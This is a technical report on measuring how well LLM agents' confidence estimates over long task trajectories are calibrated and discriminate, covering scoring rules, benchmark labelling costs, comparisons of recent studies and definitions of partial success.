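# Measuring the quality of uncertainty estimates over long agent trajectories

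## Agents, trajectories and what a good confidence estimate is

An agent here is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads what has happened so far, chooses an action such as sending a message or calling a software tool, receives the result, and repeats until the task ends. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompts and tools and sets the limits. These usually include a step budget, which is the maximum number of steps before the harness stops the run.

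A confidence estimate is a stated probability that one step of an agent's run is correct, or that the whole task will succeed. People who deploy agents want these estimates so they can decide when to let an agent continue, when to hand its work to a person and when to stop it. For that, the estimates have to be good in a sense that people can check against actual outcomes. Statisticians have had tools for checking single forecasts for decades, and most of this section explains them.

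### One run, step by step

Take an airline's customer-service agent. A customer writes that she wants to move her Tuesday flight to Thursday, and the run goes like this:

1. The agent asks for her customer number, and she gives it.
2. It looks up the booking. The database returns a ticket in the cheapest fare class.
3. It checks the airline's rules, which forbid changes to such tickets but allow a cancellation.
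4. It searches for Thursday flights and finds two with free seats.
5. It explains that it would have to cancel and rebook, gives both prices, and she picks the earlier flight.
6. It cancels the old ticket.
7. It books the new one, and the database confirms the booking.

A trajectory, or run, is the full record of actions and observations, in order. The history at a step is the part of that record up to that step, so the history after step 4 runs from the customer's first message to the list of two flights. A checkpoint is a point where an evaluator reads a confidence estimate to score it later. Here, an evaluator might place checkpoints after steps 2, 4 and 6. The sequence of estimates read at these checkpoints is a running forecast.

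The outcome is a label for the whole run, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Here a grader would compare the final state of the database with the correct state. A step label is a judgement about one step. If the agent had searched for the wrong date at step 4 and then repeated the search correctly, step 4 would count as an error, but the run could still end with outcome 1.

The usual target for the confidence estimate cₜ after step t is Pr(Y = 1 | hₜ), the probability of eventual success (Y = 1) given the history hₜ up to that point. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, prefers this target to the correctness of the current step because long tasks have many valid solution paths, and several actions may be right at the same step.

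All of this assumes that the outcome label is correct, but it may not be. τ-bench tests customer-service agents much like the one above, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page for its original airline tasks lists known faults in 24 of the 50, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, has since made corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

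### Where the numbers come from

The simplest source of a confidence estimate is the agent's own stated probability. Hathidara's agent writes its next action and, on the line below, a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the attempt will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked a separate agent built on the same model to estimate the chance of success before, during and after a programming run. This second agent could read the files but not change them.

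Token probabilities are another source. The model assigns a probability to every word fragment it writes, and an average of these over the run serves as a measure of confidence. One can also run the same task several times and measure how much the runs agree, or train a separate statistical model on finished runs with known outcomes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) trains such a model on features of the run's confidence signals, such as how they change from step to step. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) uses the agent's internal activations instead.

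*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of the first three methods. Providers of frontier models often do not release token probabilities. Repeated runs multiply the cost of a task that is already long. Asking the model to state a probability costs almost nothing and works with any model, but no theory explains why the stated probability should be right. These drawbacks matter little for scoring, because the same scores apply to any number between 0 and 1, whatever its source.

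### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimate c is calibrated if Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that it takes, where Y = 1 means that the run succeeds. For example, about 70% of the runs rated 0.7 should succeed. Discrimination is how well an estimate gives successful runs higher values than failed ones. It depends only on how the estimate ranks the runs.

An estimate can be well calibrated without distinguishing successes from failures, or the reverse. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of its tasks. A forecaster who writes 0.4 on every run is perfectly calibrated, a point that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes about constant forecasts in general. But these forecasts give no reason to check one run rather than another. A second forecaster writes 0.95 on every run that will succeed and 0.85 on every run that will fail. These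 probabilities are badly calibrated, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use them to separate the successes from the failures without error.

Bad scaling is the easier fault to fix. With enough finished runs, one can fit a rising curve from stated values to observed frequencies and use it to correct the probabilities without changing the order of the runs. Platt scaling, which uses an S-shaped curve, is a common choice. However, this correction can't distinguish between two runs that received the same stated value.

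### Four scores on ten runs

The table below shows ten invented runs, four of which succeed. The agent's forecast takes three values. The constant forecast is always the base rate, 0.4, and the inflated forecast is the badly scaled one from the previous paragraphs.

| Run | Outcome | Agent's forecast | Constant forecast | Inflated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
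| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.85 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. One sorts the n forecasts into bins, takes the gap in each bin k between the mean forecast mₖ and the share of successes sₖ, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of runs nₖ:

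ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |sₖ − mₖ|

With one bin for each distinct value, the agent's forecast has an ECE of 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.6| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.2| = 0.24. The forecast is too high in every bin, so the ECE equals the signed gap, which is the mean forecast minus the success rate (0.64 − 0.40). The two differ when the forecast is too high in some bins and too low in others. The inflated forecast is slightly too low on the successes, so its ECE is 0.53 while its signed gap is +0.49. ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that this can change which method scores best. It is also biased in small samples.

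The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)²

For the agent's forecast, the ten squared distances add up to 2.16, so their mean is 0.216. The three failures at 0.6 contribute 1.08, half of the total, and the failure at 0.9 contributes 0.81.

The log score takes the negative logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that happened, and again lower is better:

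Log score = −(1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − Yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

This comes to 0.632 for the agent's forecast. The log score penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. For a failed run rated 0.99, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. For a failed run rated exactly 1, the log score is infinite. This problem arises in practice with agents. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the run averaged 99%, but 22% of the runs succeeded.

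AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random success has a higher forecast than a random failure, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(c of a success > c of a failure) + ½ · Pr(the two are equal)

Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The agent's forecast is higher for the success in 17 pairs, tied in six and higher for the failure in one. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (17 + 3) / 24 = 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

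| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 0.24 | 0.216 | 0.632 | 0.83 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 0.53 | 0.435 | 1.159 | 1.00 |

The constant forecast has the best ECE and the inflated forecast has the best AUROC, so anyone who reported only one of these metrics would pick the wrong forecast by the Brier and log scores. The agent's forecast is best on both of those, though only slightly better than the constant forecast.

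Those two scores are also proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. This property makes them the standard choice for probabilities. The proof for the Brier score takes one line, which Hathidara gives in an equivalent form. If the real chance of success is p, the expected value of (c − Y)² is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The forecaster can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when c = p.

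The absolute error |c − Y| does not reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Its expected value is p + c(1 − 2p), which is linear in c, so a forecaster who believes the chance of success is 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. A test that used this score would push agents towards the overconfidence it was meant to detect.

Real agents show both kinds of failure. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates from three leading models of early 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding software repairs. After the run, the reviewing agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex put the chance of success at 73% on average, but only 35% of the repairs were right. The ECE was 0.42 and the AUROC was 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.01, but the rescaled estimates still barely separated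 good repairs from bad ones, because fitting a rising curve cannot improve the ranking. Ranking is often weak elsewhere too. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Oh and colleagues tested stated probabilities and two measures based on token probabilities, using two models in two customer-service domains, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

### Splitting the Brier score

Because the Brier score reacts to calibration and discrimination together, a single value does not reveal which of them is at fault. Murphy's decomposition of 1973, which Lin and colleagues recommend for this reason, separates them. Write s for the overall success rate. If all forecasts in a bin are equal, then exactly

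Brier = Σₖ (nₖ / n)(mₖ − sₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / n)(sₖ − s)² + s(1 − s)

The first sum is reliability, a squared version of the calibration gap. Smaller is better, though the name leads many readers to expect the opposite. The second sum is resolution, which lowers the score and grows as success rates differ more between bins. The last term is the base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the tasks and the agent's success on them.

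For the agent's forecast the split is 0.066 − 0.090 + 0.240 = 0.216. For the constant forecast it is 0 − 0 + 0.240. The inflated forecast has the worst reliability, 0.435, and the highest resolution possible, 0.240, which cancels the base-rate term completely. If somebody rescaled all three perfectly, the first term would vanish, leaving Brier scores of 0.150, 0.240 and 0. Resolution is therefore the part worth having, since rescaling can supply the rest. (Ten runs are far too few to fit such a curve in earnest.)

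Mammen and colleagues report a case that nearly matches the constant forecast. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 200 Bash command-line tasks, where it succeeded 22.5% of the time, and tested several confidence estimates on runs held out from the fitting. Calibrated token probabilities had a nearly perfect ECE of 0.006, but their AUROC of 0.482 was slightly worse than guessing. Their Brier score was 0.175, while forecasting 0.225 on every run would score 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.174. On the same runs, an estimate built from changes in the model's internal activations had a better AUROC (0.727) and Brier score (0.162), but its ECE was much worse (0.093), so ranking by ECE would have put the uninformative token probabilities first.

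Because of the base-rate term, Brier scores from different sets of tasks are also not comparable. In the same study, an estimate for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on Python tasks had an AUROC of 0.711 and a Brier score of 0.216. This Brier score is worse than that of the useless Bash forecast only because the Python success rate was 51%, at which a constant forecast scores 0.250. The sensible comparison is always with the constant forecast on the same runs.

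### Acting only above a threshold

Most users of a confidence estimate want it to help them make a decision. The simplest case is selective prediction, which accepts the agent's work when the estimate reaches a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of runs accepted, and selective risk is the failure rate among them. For the agent's forecast in the table, a threshold of 0.9 gives 40% coverage and 25% risk, a threshold of 0.6 gives 80% coverage and 50% risk, and accepting every run gives 60% risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The inflated forecast reaches 40% coverage with no failures, whereas the constant forecast can only accept every run or none.

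The curve depends only on the ranking, but calibration matters when someone has to choose the threshold from the benefit g of a success and the harm l of a failure. Acting has positive expected value when c · g > (1 − c) · l, that is, when c exceeds l / (g + l). Suppose a botched rebooking does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. The threshold is then 0.8, so the four runs that the agent rated 0.9 all pass. Three succeed and gain 3 units in total, but one fails and loses 4, so the airline would have done better to block all four. The rule for setting the threshold was correct, but the agent gave a probability of 0.9 to runs that succeeded only 75% of the time.

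Even a calibrated probability does not settle every such decision. Lin and colleagues note that two runs may have the same risk of failure but differ greatly in how easily the damage can be undone. For example, opening the wrong file is harmless, but an email sent to the wrong recipient can't be taken back. The decision to intervene depends on how much intervening would improve the outcome, which is a different quantity from the risk of failure.

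### What a long run adds

Everything so far treats a run as one forecast and one outcome. An agent that states a probability at each of 30 steps makes 300 forecasts over ten runs, but there are still only ten outcomes. Each step gets the label of its run, success or failure, so a run that fails for an odd reason counts as 30 failures. Hathidara says some of his error margins are too narrow because he computed them by resampling steps, even though the steps of one run share a label. For his tests on live agents, he resampled whole tasks instead.

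Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent also influences the outcome it predicts. Hathidara's agent produces its action and its confidence together from the same history, and the action helps determine whether the confidence was justified. The agent should report its chance of success given how it will go on to behave. A different model or harness continuing from the same point would have a different chance.

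The forecast may also change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the booking agent estimates its chance of success at 0.5 after step 4 because it cannot tell which flight the customer wants. It asks her, she answers, and the run succeeds. Oh and colleagues regard this as the proper use of early uncertainty. A score that compares the 0.5 with the final success still penalises the agent for it, unless the estimate already accounted for the question and its likely answer. Scoring is harder still if a person takes over whenever the estimate drops, because nobody learns how the agent would have finished alone.

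Runs also differ in length. Only the longer ones reach step 25, so an evaluator who checks calibration there is looking at a smaller and different group of runs than at step 2. Kaddour and colleagues instead place checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of each run, which includes every run at each checkpoint, but an evaluator can locate these points only after the run is over. Length is also often correlated with the outcome. If an agent tends to finish its easy tasks quickly and take many steps on the ones it will fail, a forecast that falls with every step will rank the steps of successful runs above those of failed ones without using any information about the work. Hathidara built a predictor from only the step number and the length of the agent's output, and its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.86 in three text-based environments.

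## Why so few methods have been validated

Lin and colleagues list ten methods for estimating the reliability of a whole agent run, eight of them published in 2026. Tests that apply several methods to the same runs are harder to find. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compares the three main families of estimates under matched conditions, and Bouchard and Chauhan knew of no earlier study that had done so systematically.

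A common explanation is that the data cost too much. The argument has four steps:

1. To validate a method, researchers need agent runs with labels.
2. Labels for agent runs are expensive.
3. Few labelled runs therefore exist.
4. Researchers have therefore validated few methods.

Oh and colleagues call the lack of finely graded benchmarks a natural bottleneck, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* keeps its statistical model small partly because running agents and grading them by hand is expensive. Here, a method counts as validated if its estimates beat a constant forecast at the agent's success rate, on runs not used to build the method. Whether validation requires expensive labels depends on what the estimates are about.

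### What each kind of label costs

Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks released between February 2023 and February 2026 and sorted them by how finely each one grades a run. Their sample is not exhaustive and comes mostly from preprints, so the proportion in each category is only a rough guide.

| What the benchmark grades | Number of benchmarks | Examples | What someone has to make | What the labels can test |
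|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run, once | 30 | SWE-bench, τ²-bench, GAIA | One grading rule per task | Forecasts of success, at any checkpoint |
| Milestones | 10 | AgentBoard, PaperBench, TheAgentCompany | A list of intermediate goals per task | Forecasts of partial progress; roughly where a run failed |
| Every turn | 4 | Mind2Web, API-Bank | A judgement or reference answer per turn | Confidence in single steps; exactly where a run failed |

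A benchmark's author writes one rule per task for grading whole runs. On τ²-bench, for example, a program checks things like the final state of the database. Writing the task and its rule may take days, but every run after that is labeled automatically, so the only remaining expense is running the agent.

Free-text answers are harder to grade with a program. *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, from Salesforce AI Research, used Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge whether the agent was right, given the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer. On a sample also graded by human experts, the model agreed with them 90–95% of the time. This method is cheap, but it leaves some wrong labels in the data.

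Milestones take more work to define because the author also has to decide which intermediate events count. In the airline example, these might be finding the booking, getting the customer's agreement to a new flight and cancelling the old ticket. The list can still be reused for every later run of the same task.

Step labels are more expensive than other kinds of labels. Human annotators have to label each new run from scratch because different agents take different routes. Oh and colleagues report that a run can exceed a hundred steps and that an annotator may need a couple of hours just to understand the task and its policies, though they give no prices. They also say that using a frontier model as the annotator is too expensive for many researchers. A benchmark can avoid repeated annotation by fixing one reference action for every turn, but then it marks valid alternatives as wrong.

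Cheaper sources of step labels exist, but each works only for some tasks. Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, because it provides exact labels for every step. They also note that tests and type checkers can partly determine whether a coding agent's step was correct. Neither source helps much with labeling a customer-service conversation.

A third source is Math-Shepherd, a method from mathematical reasoning. It starts from each intermediate state, has the model finish the problem several times and records the share of successes. Ten continuations from each of 30 steps would take 300 partial runs per trajectory, and each share would have a standard error of up to 0.16. The method also requires returning the environment to an earlier state, which a live booking system does not allow once the agent has cancelled the ticket. Lin and colleagues observe that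 the share estimates the chance of eventual success given the history. This is different from whether the step was correct.

### What outcomes alone can test

The second step of the argument, that labels are expensive, is much weaker for forecasts of success. Lin and colleagues point out that to score such a forecast at a checkpoint, an evaluator needs only the forecast and the final outcome, which is usually the cheapest label to obtain. Suppose the airline agent gave its chance of success as 0.6 after step 2, 0.7 after step 4 and 0.9 after step 6, and the run succeeded. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, and computing them doesn't require anyone to judge whether step 4 was correct. Step labels are needed to check whether an agent's confidence in each step is calibrated, or to find the step at which a run went wrong.

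The pilot study by Oh and colleagues supports this point. τ²-bench has no labels for single turns, so they compared one aggregate uncertainty estimate per run with the final reward. Two models each attempted 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks once, which produced 456 labelled runs without human annotation. However, Kimi-K2.5 solved 110 of its 114 telecom tasks, so the AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.66 in that setting are based on only four failures, a weakness that step labels would not have fixed.

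The label needed for forecasts of success seems to be widely available, since 30 of the 44 benchmarks in the survey supply it. The argument from cost holds only for step confidence and for locating failures.

Oh and colleagues argue that predicting eventual failure is too narrow a goal, because it reduces a long process to one number and discards information that would make the estimate useful. An engineer who wants to know which tool call to repair needs finer labels. But someone deciding whether to let the agent continue mostly needs its chance of success, and the outcome of the run is the right thing to check that estimate against.

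### The shortage of shared runs

A benchmark supplies tasks and a way to grade them, but comparing two methods also requires running an agent on those tasks, saving the runs and computing both methods' uncertainty estimates on each one. If every research group uses its own model and harness, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a better method or from easier runs.

Lin and colleagues looked for a public collection of agent runs from several domains, released under one protocol for comparing uncertainty estimates. They found none in their corpus of 120 core papers and 454 further works. The resources they describe each cover only part of this. One measures how retrieving documents changes uncertainty, but its runs are short. Another traces false statements to the component that produced them but does not test whether a confidence score could have predicted them.

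The paper is dated August 2026 and the last quarter in its corpus is incomplete, so the finding cannot cover anything released later. The search also used keywords about uncertainty, so it could easily have missed, for example, a set of runs published for training agents.

Saved transcripts with outcomes would not be enough for every method, which qualifies the claim by Lin and colleagues. Outcomes are enough to score an existing estimate, but producing the estimate may require much more. Lin and colleagues could not compute three of the published methods on their own runs because one needs weights trained on labelled situations, another needs samples of alternative paths and the third needs signals from separate stages of the agent. A useful shared release would therefore have to include token probabilities and several runs of each task, along with the transcripts, the outcomes and the rules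 used to determine those outcomes. It would also have to specify the checkpoints at which everyone reads the estimates.

The field is also young, and Lin and colleagues found almost no papers on uncertainty in agents before 2024. Missing code limits comparisons between methods. The Salesforce team did not compare its method directly with SAUP and UProp, two earlier methods for combining uncertainty across steps, because neither had a public implementation.

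### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

The Salesforce team's method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), has one of the broader tests so far. It works in three stages. First, the harness saves the probability of every token that the agent writes, grouped by step. Next, a program turns these probabilities into 48 numbers. Nineteen describe how confidence changes, such as its average rise from one step to the next. Fourteen describe the first and last steps, ten describe how unstable the probabilities are within steps, and five describe the length and shape of the run. Finally, a logistic regression combines the 48 numbers x into one estimate:

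C = σ(w · x + b)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b are fitted to runs with known outcomes. A reduced version of HTC penalises non-zero weights, so that many become exactly zero. It kept an average of 5 to 23 features, depending on the benchmark.

The tested version gives an estimate only after a run ends, because its features include the last step. The team proposes applying the same features to unfinished runs, but its main results are for finished ones.

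On seven of the test's eight benchmarks, the agent answers a question or solves a problem using Python and web search. The eighth, GAIA, is the smallest and often requires long plans and several tools. These are the five-fold cross-validation results for the reduced version with GPT-4.1. The team repeatedly fits the model on four fifths of the runs and scores it on the rest.

| Benchmark | Runs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
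|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 500 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| HotpotQA | 500 | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 |
| StrategyQA | 500 | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 |
| GPQA | 448 | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | 500 | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 500 | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

The most striking improvement is on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where the agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.656 and HTC had an ECE of 0.031. Most of this gain probably comes from correcting the overall level of the estimates. If an estimate is too high throughout and varies little between runs, its Brier score is close to ECE² + s(1 − s), where s is the success rate. The average token probability in the last step had a Brier score of 0.561 and an ECE of 0.686. This leaves about 0.090 for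 s(1 − s), so the agent succeeded on roughly 10% of the questions. Forecasting 0.1 on every run would therefore also give a Brier score of about 0.090, the same as HTC. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same calculation gives about 0.23 for a constant forecast, and HTC did modestly better at 0.213.

The calibrated baselines were also weak. The team corrected the token probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each estimate by one fitted number. This can pull a high estimate down towards 0.5 but never below it. With a success rate near 10%, high estimates therefore stay at least 0.4 too high, which matches the reported ECEs of 0.433 and 0.436 after scaling. The team did not include Platt scaling as a baseline, which can also shift the estimates and so could have removed most of that gap.

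AUROC gives a fairer comparison, since such rescaling hardly affects it. HTC scored 0.752 on SimpleQA, against 0.699 for the best baseline, and 0.706 on GPQA, against 0.649. On Humanity's Last Exam the scores were 0.644 and 0.628, a difference smaller than the 0.020 spread between repeated fits of HTC. All these figures may be slightly too high, since the team chose the penalty strength using ECE, Brier score and AUROC averaged across the folds.

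The AUROC rose to 0.843 when the team pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, higher than on any single benchmark in the table. Pooling probably made the problem easier. If a model can recognise from the features that a run comes from Humanity's Last Exam, it can assign a low probability from the benchmark alone. The five length and shape features alone reached 0.783 on the pooled runs.

HTC nevertheless shows that a simple method may need little data. On SimpleQA, with between 100 and 400 runs, it had lower average error than five more flexible models, including neural networks that read the raw sequence of probabilities, and its results varied much less from fit to fit. It also improved on the raw estimates of all six language models tested on SimpleQA. These results don't establish how well it works on unfamiliar kinds of task.

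### Three families carried over from single answers

Bouchard and Chauhan tested whether methods designed for single answers still work for agent runs. They used five models (GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) and scored 2,390 runs. The tasks came from τ²-bench (114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks) and the multi-turn part of BFCL-v4, a test of tool use (200 tasks). The survey counts BFCL among the benchmarks with milestones, but Bouchard and Chauhan needed only one success label per run. They also sampled three more runs for every task, with some randomness in the model's choices, to measure agreement.

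The first family of methods uses token probabilities. The experimenter computes a score for each turn and then combines the scores, for instance by taking their mean, their minimum or only the first one. This choice strongly affected how well the result separated successes from failures. For GPT-4o mini on the telecom tasks, the probability of the whole action had an AUROC of 0.61 using only the first turn and 0.38 averaged over all turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on the same tasks, the first turn gave 0.23 and the average gave 0.73. Across the twenty combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC of the averaged score ranged from 0.30 to 0.73 and fell below 0.5 in nine. A developer who picked a rule based on one of these experiments could easily get a score that tends to rank failures above successes in another.

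The second family measures agreement between repeated runs. Suppose the original run of the airline task used five kinds of action: messages to the customer, a booking lookup, a flight search, a cancellation and a new booking. Two of the three extra runs used the same five, and the third left out the cancellation. Action-set consistency compares the original with each extra run, divides the number of kinds of action they share by the number that either used, and averages the results. This gives (1 + 1 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.93, even though the third run left the customer with two tickets. The trajectory equivalence rate is the share of extra runs that another language model judges to have reached the same outcome as the original, which here would be two thirds. With three extra runs, this rate can take only four values, so many runs get the same score.

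In the third family, a model reviews the transcript once, up to the agent's last action, and estimates the probability that the run succeeded. Its input includes the same policy and tool descriptions that the agent had, but not the hidden instructions that define success.

Measures of agreement between runs were often the strongest family, and the two just described usually ranked highest within it. The single review was the best low-compute option in most settings. No family was reliable for every model and dataset. Agreement can mislead because it measures whether the agent would do the same thing again, so an agent that misreads the refund policy the same way four times gets a perfect agreement score.

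The evidence for a ranking within any one setting is weak. Bouchard and Chauhan report 95% intervals with a median half-width of 0.10, counting only settings with at least 20 runs of the rarer outcome. They treat rankings within a setting as descriptive and rely on patterns that recur across settings.

### How far the results can be compared

| | Oh and colleagues | *Agentic Confidence Calibration* | Bouchard and Chauhan |
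|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | τ²-bench: retail, telecom | Seven question sets and GAIA | BFCL-v4; τ²-bench: retail, airline, telecom |
| Models | GPT-4.1, Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-4.1 in the main results; six on SimpleQA | Five, including gpt-oss-20b |
| Source of outcome labels | Benchmark's own checks | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Benchmark's own checks |
| Fitted on labelled runs | No | Yes | No |
| Estimate covers | The finished run | The finished run | The run up to the last action |

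The two larger studies share one model, gpt-oss-20b, but no benchmark. HTC's AUROC of 0.752 on SimpleQA therefore cannot be compared with an AUROC from telecom support, where the tasks, failures and success rate all differ. HTC was also fitted to labelled runs from the same benchmark, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan did not fit their scores to outcomes.

Even when two studies used the same tasks, their conditions differed. Oh and colleagues ran the retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench, as did Bouchard and Chauhan. In these tasks, another language model plays the customer, which was Kimi-K2.5 in the first study and GPT-4.1 mini in the second. Both studies report results for stated confidence, but they measured it differently. Oh and colleagues asked the agent at every turn how likely its current action was to be correct and averaged the answers, while Bouchard and Chauhan asked once, at the end,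 whether the whole run had succeeded.

A direct comparison would not require new labels. HTC needs the token probabilities from a single run, and Bouchard and Chauhan saved the five highest probabilities for every token in their runs. They could fit HTC on some of those tasks and score it on the others, alongside the three families they have already tested. To learn whether any of these estimates works as a running forecast, they would also have to compute them at checkpoints during each run, using only what the agent had done by then.

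## What counts as success when a task is partly done

So far, this report has treated every run as either a success or a failure. Many real runs end with the task partly done, and a forecast such as "80% chance of success" can't be scored until evaluators define success. They can choose from at least four definitions, and the correct forecast for the same agent may differ under each.

### Four forecasts for one agent

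The airline task can be divided into four subgoals: find the booking, agree on a new flight with the customer, cancel the old ticket and book the new one. Suppose an agent completes all four in half of its runs. In the other half, it completes the first three but doesn't book the new flight, because it wrongly assumes that the cancellation tool has already done so.

An evaluator could count a run as a success only if it meets every requirement, or could count any run whose score passes some threshold, such as 75%. Instead of a yes-or-no label, the evaluator could record the fraction of milestones completed, or of points earned on a rubric (a list of grading criteria). The fourth option is to estimate what the result is worth to the customer, including any damage done on the way. For this estimate, we assume as before that a botched rebooking does four times as much harm as a correct one does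 good.

| Definition of the outcome | All four subgoals done | New booking missing | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every requirement met | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| At least 75% of requirements met | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fraction of requirements met | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Value to the customer | +1 | −4 | −1.5 |

Here 0.5 and 1.0 are probabilities, 0.875 is the average share of the work completed, and −1.5 is the average gain per run.

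If the agent and the evaluator define success differently, a well-informed agent will look miscalibrated. Suppose the agent reports 0.875 because it is estimating how much of the task it will finish, but the evaluator scores it on full success, which happens half the time. The signed gap is +0.375 and the Brier score is 0.39, compared with 0.25 for an agent that reports 0.5. The question therefore has to include the definition. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) used the same wording for yes-or-no questions, customer service and online shopping, asking the agent for the probability that the task would "eventually be solved correctly". That is clear enough for a yes-or-no question, but in customer service it leaves unclear whether a rebooking with the wrong seat counts.

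Each definition also has a drawback. Under full success, a run that completes three subgoals gets the same label as a run that does nothing. Under the 75% threshold, this agent never fails, so the AUROC of its forecasts is undefined. Raising the threshold to 80% would lower the correct forecast from 1.0 to 0.5 with no change in the agent. The fraction doesn't show which subgoal is missing. Value is closest to what the airline cares about, but someone has to put a number on the harm, and reasonable people may choose different numbers.

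### Scoring a graded outcome

Let Z be the fraction of the task completed and m the forecast of that fraction. Squared error works much as it did for outcomes of 1 and 0. Its expected value is

E[(m − Z)²] = Var(Z) + (m − E[Z])²

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best forecast is the expected fraction, here 0.875. Absolute error is again a poor choice because, for this agent, every forecast from 0.75 to 1 has the same expected error, 0.125.

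Squared errors on graded outcomes can look misleadingly small. In the example, a forecast of 0.875 on every run scores 0.016 because Z never falls below 0.75. A forecast of 0.80 on every run scores 0.021, which would be excellent for a yes-or-no outcome but is worse here than the score for 0.875.

The expected fraction also hides the spread of results. Another agent might finish everything in 87.5% of its runs and nothing in the rest. Its expected fraction is 0.875 too, although it fully succeeds far more often. To distinguish these agents, a forecaster has to give a probability for each possible number of completed subgoals. The ranked probability score (RPS), which weather forecasters use for ordered categories, can then score the whole distribution:

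RPS = Σₖ (Fₖ − Iₖ)², for k = 0, 1, 2, 3

Fₖ is the stated probability that the run completes at most k subgoals, and Iₖ is 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each term is a Brier score for one yes-or-no question, such as "Did the run complete at most two subgoals?" A forecaster minimises every term by reporting its true probabilities, so the sum is also a proper scoring rule.

For the original agent, the correct distribution puts 0.5 on three subgoals and 0.5 on four, and its expected RPS is 0.25. A forecast with 0.125 on zero subgoals and 0.875 on four has the same mean, so it gets the same squared error, but its expected RPS is worse, at 0.44. The RPS penalty also grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who is certain of four subgoals gets a penalty of 1 if the run completes three and 4 if it completes none.

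The RPS requires the forecaster to supply a full distribution, whereas most methods for estimating an agent's confidence produce one number. It also still treats all subgoals as interchangeable.

Little agent-specific theory covers partly completed tasks. Raghu and colleagues prove their results for binary outcomes and list partial credit and graded success among the cases that need extensions. Oh and colleagues' definition of a good uncertainty estimate allows graded rewards, but it requires only that average uncertainty be lower for runs with higher rewards, so an estimate could meet it while being far too confident on every run.

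### When the last milestone carries all the value

Rubric designers can try to reflect value by giving important milestones more points. The airline task is a hard test for this approach, because the customer gets nothing from the first three subgoals unless the agent also books the new flight.

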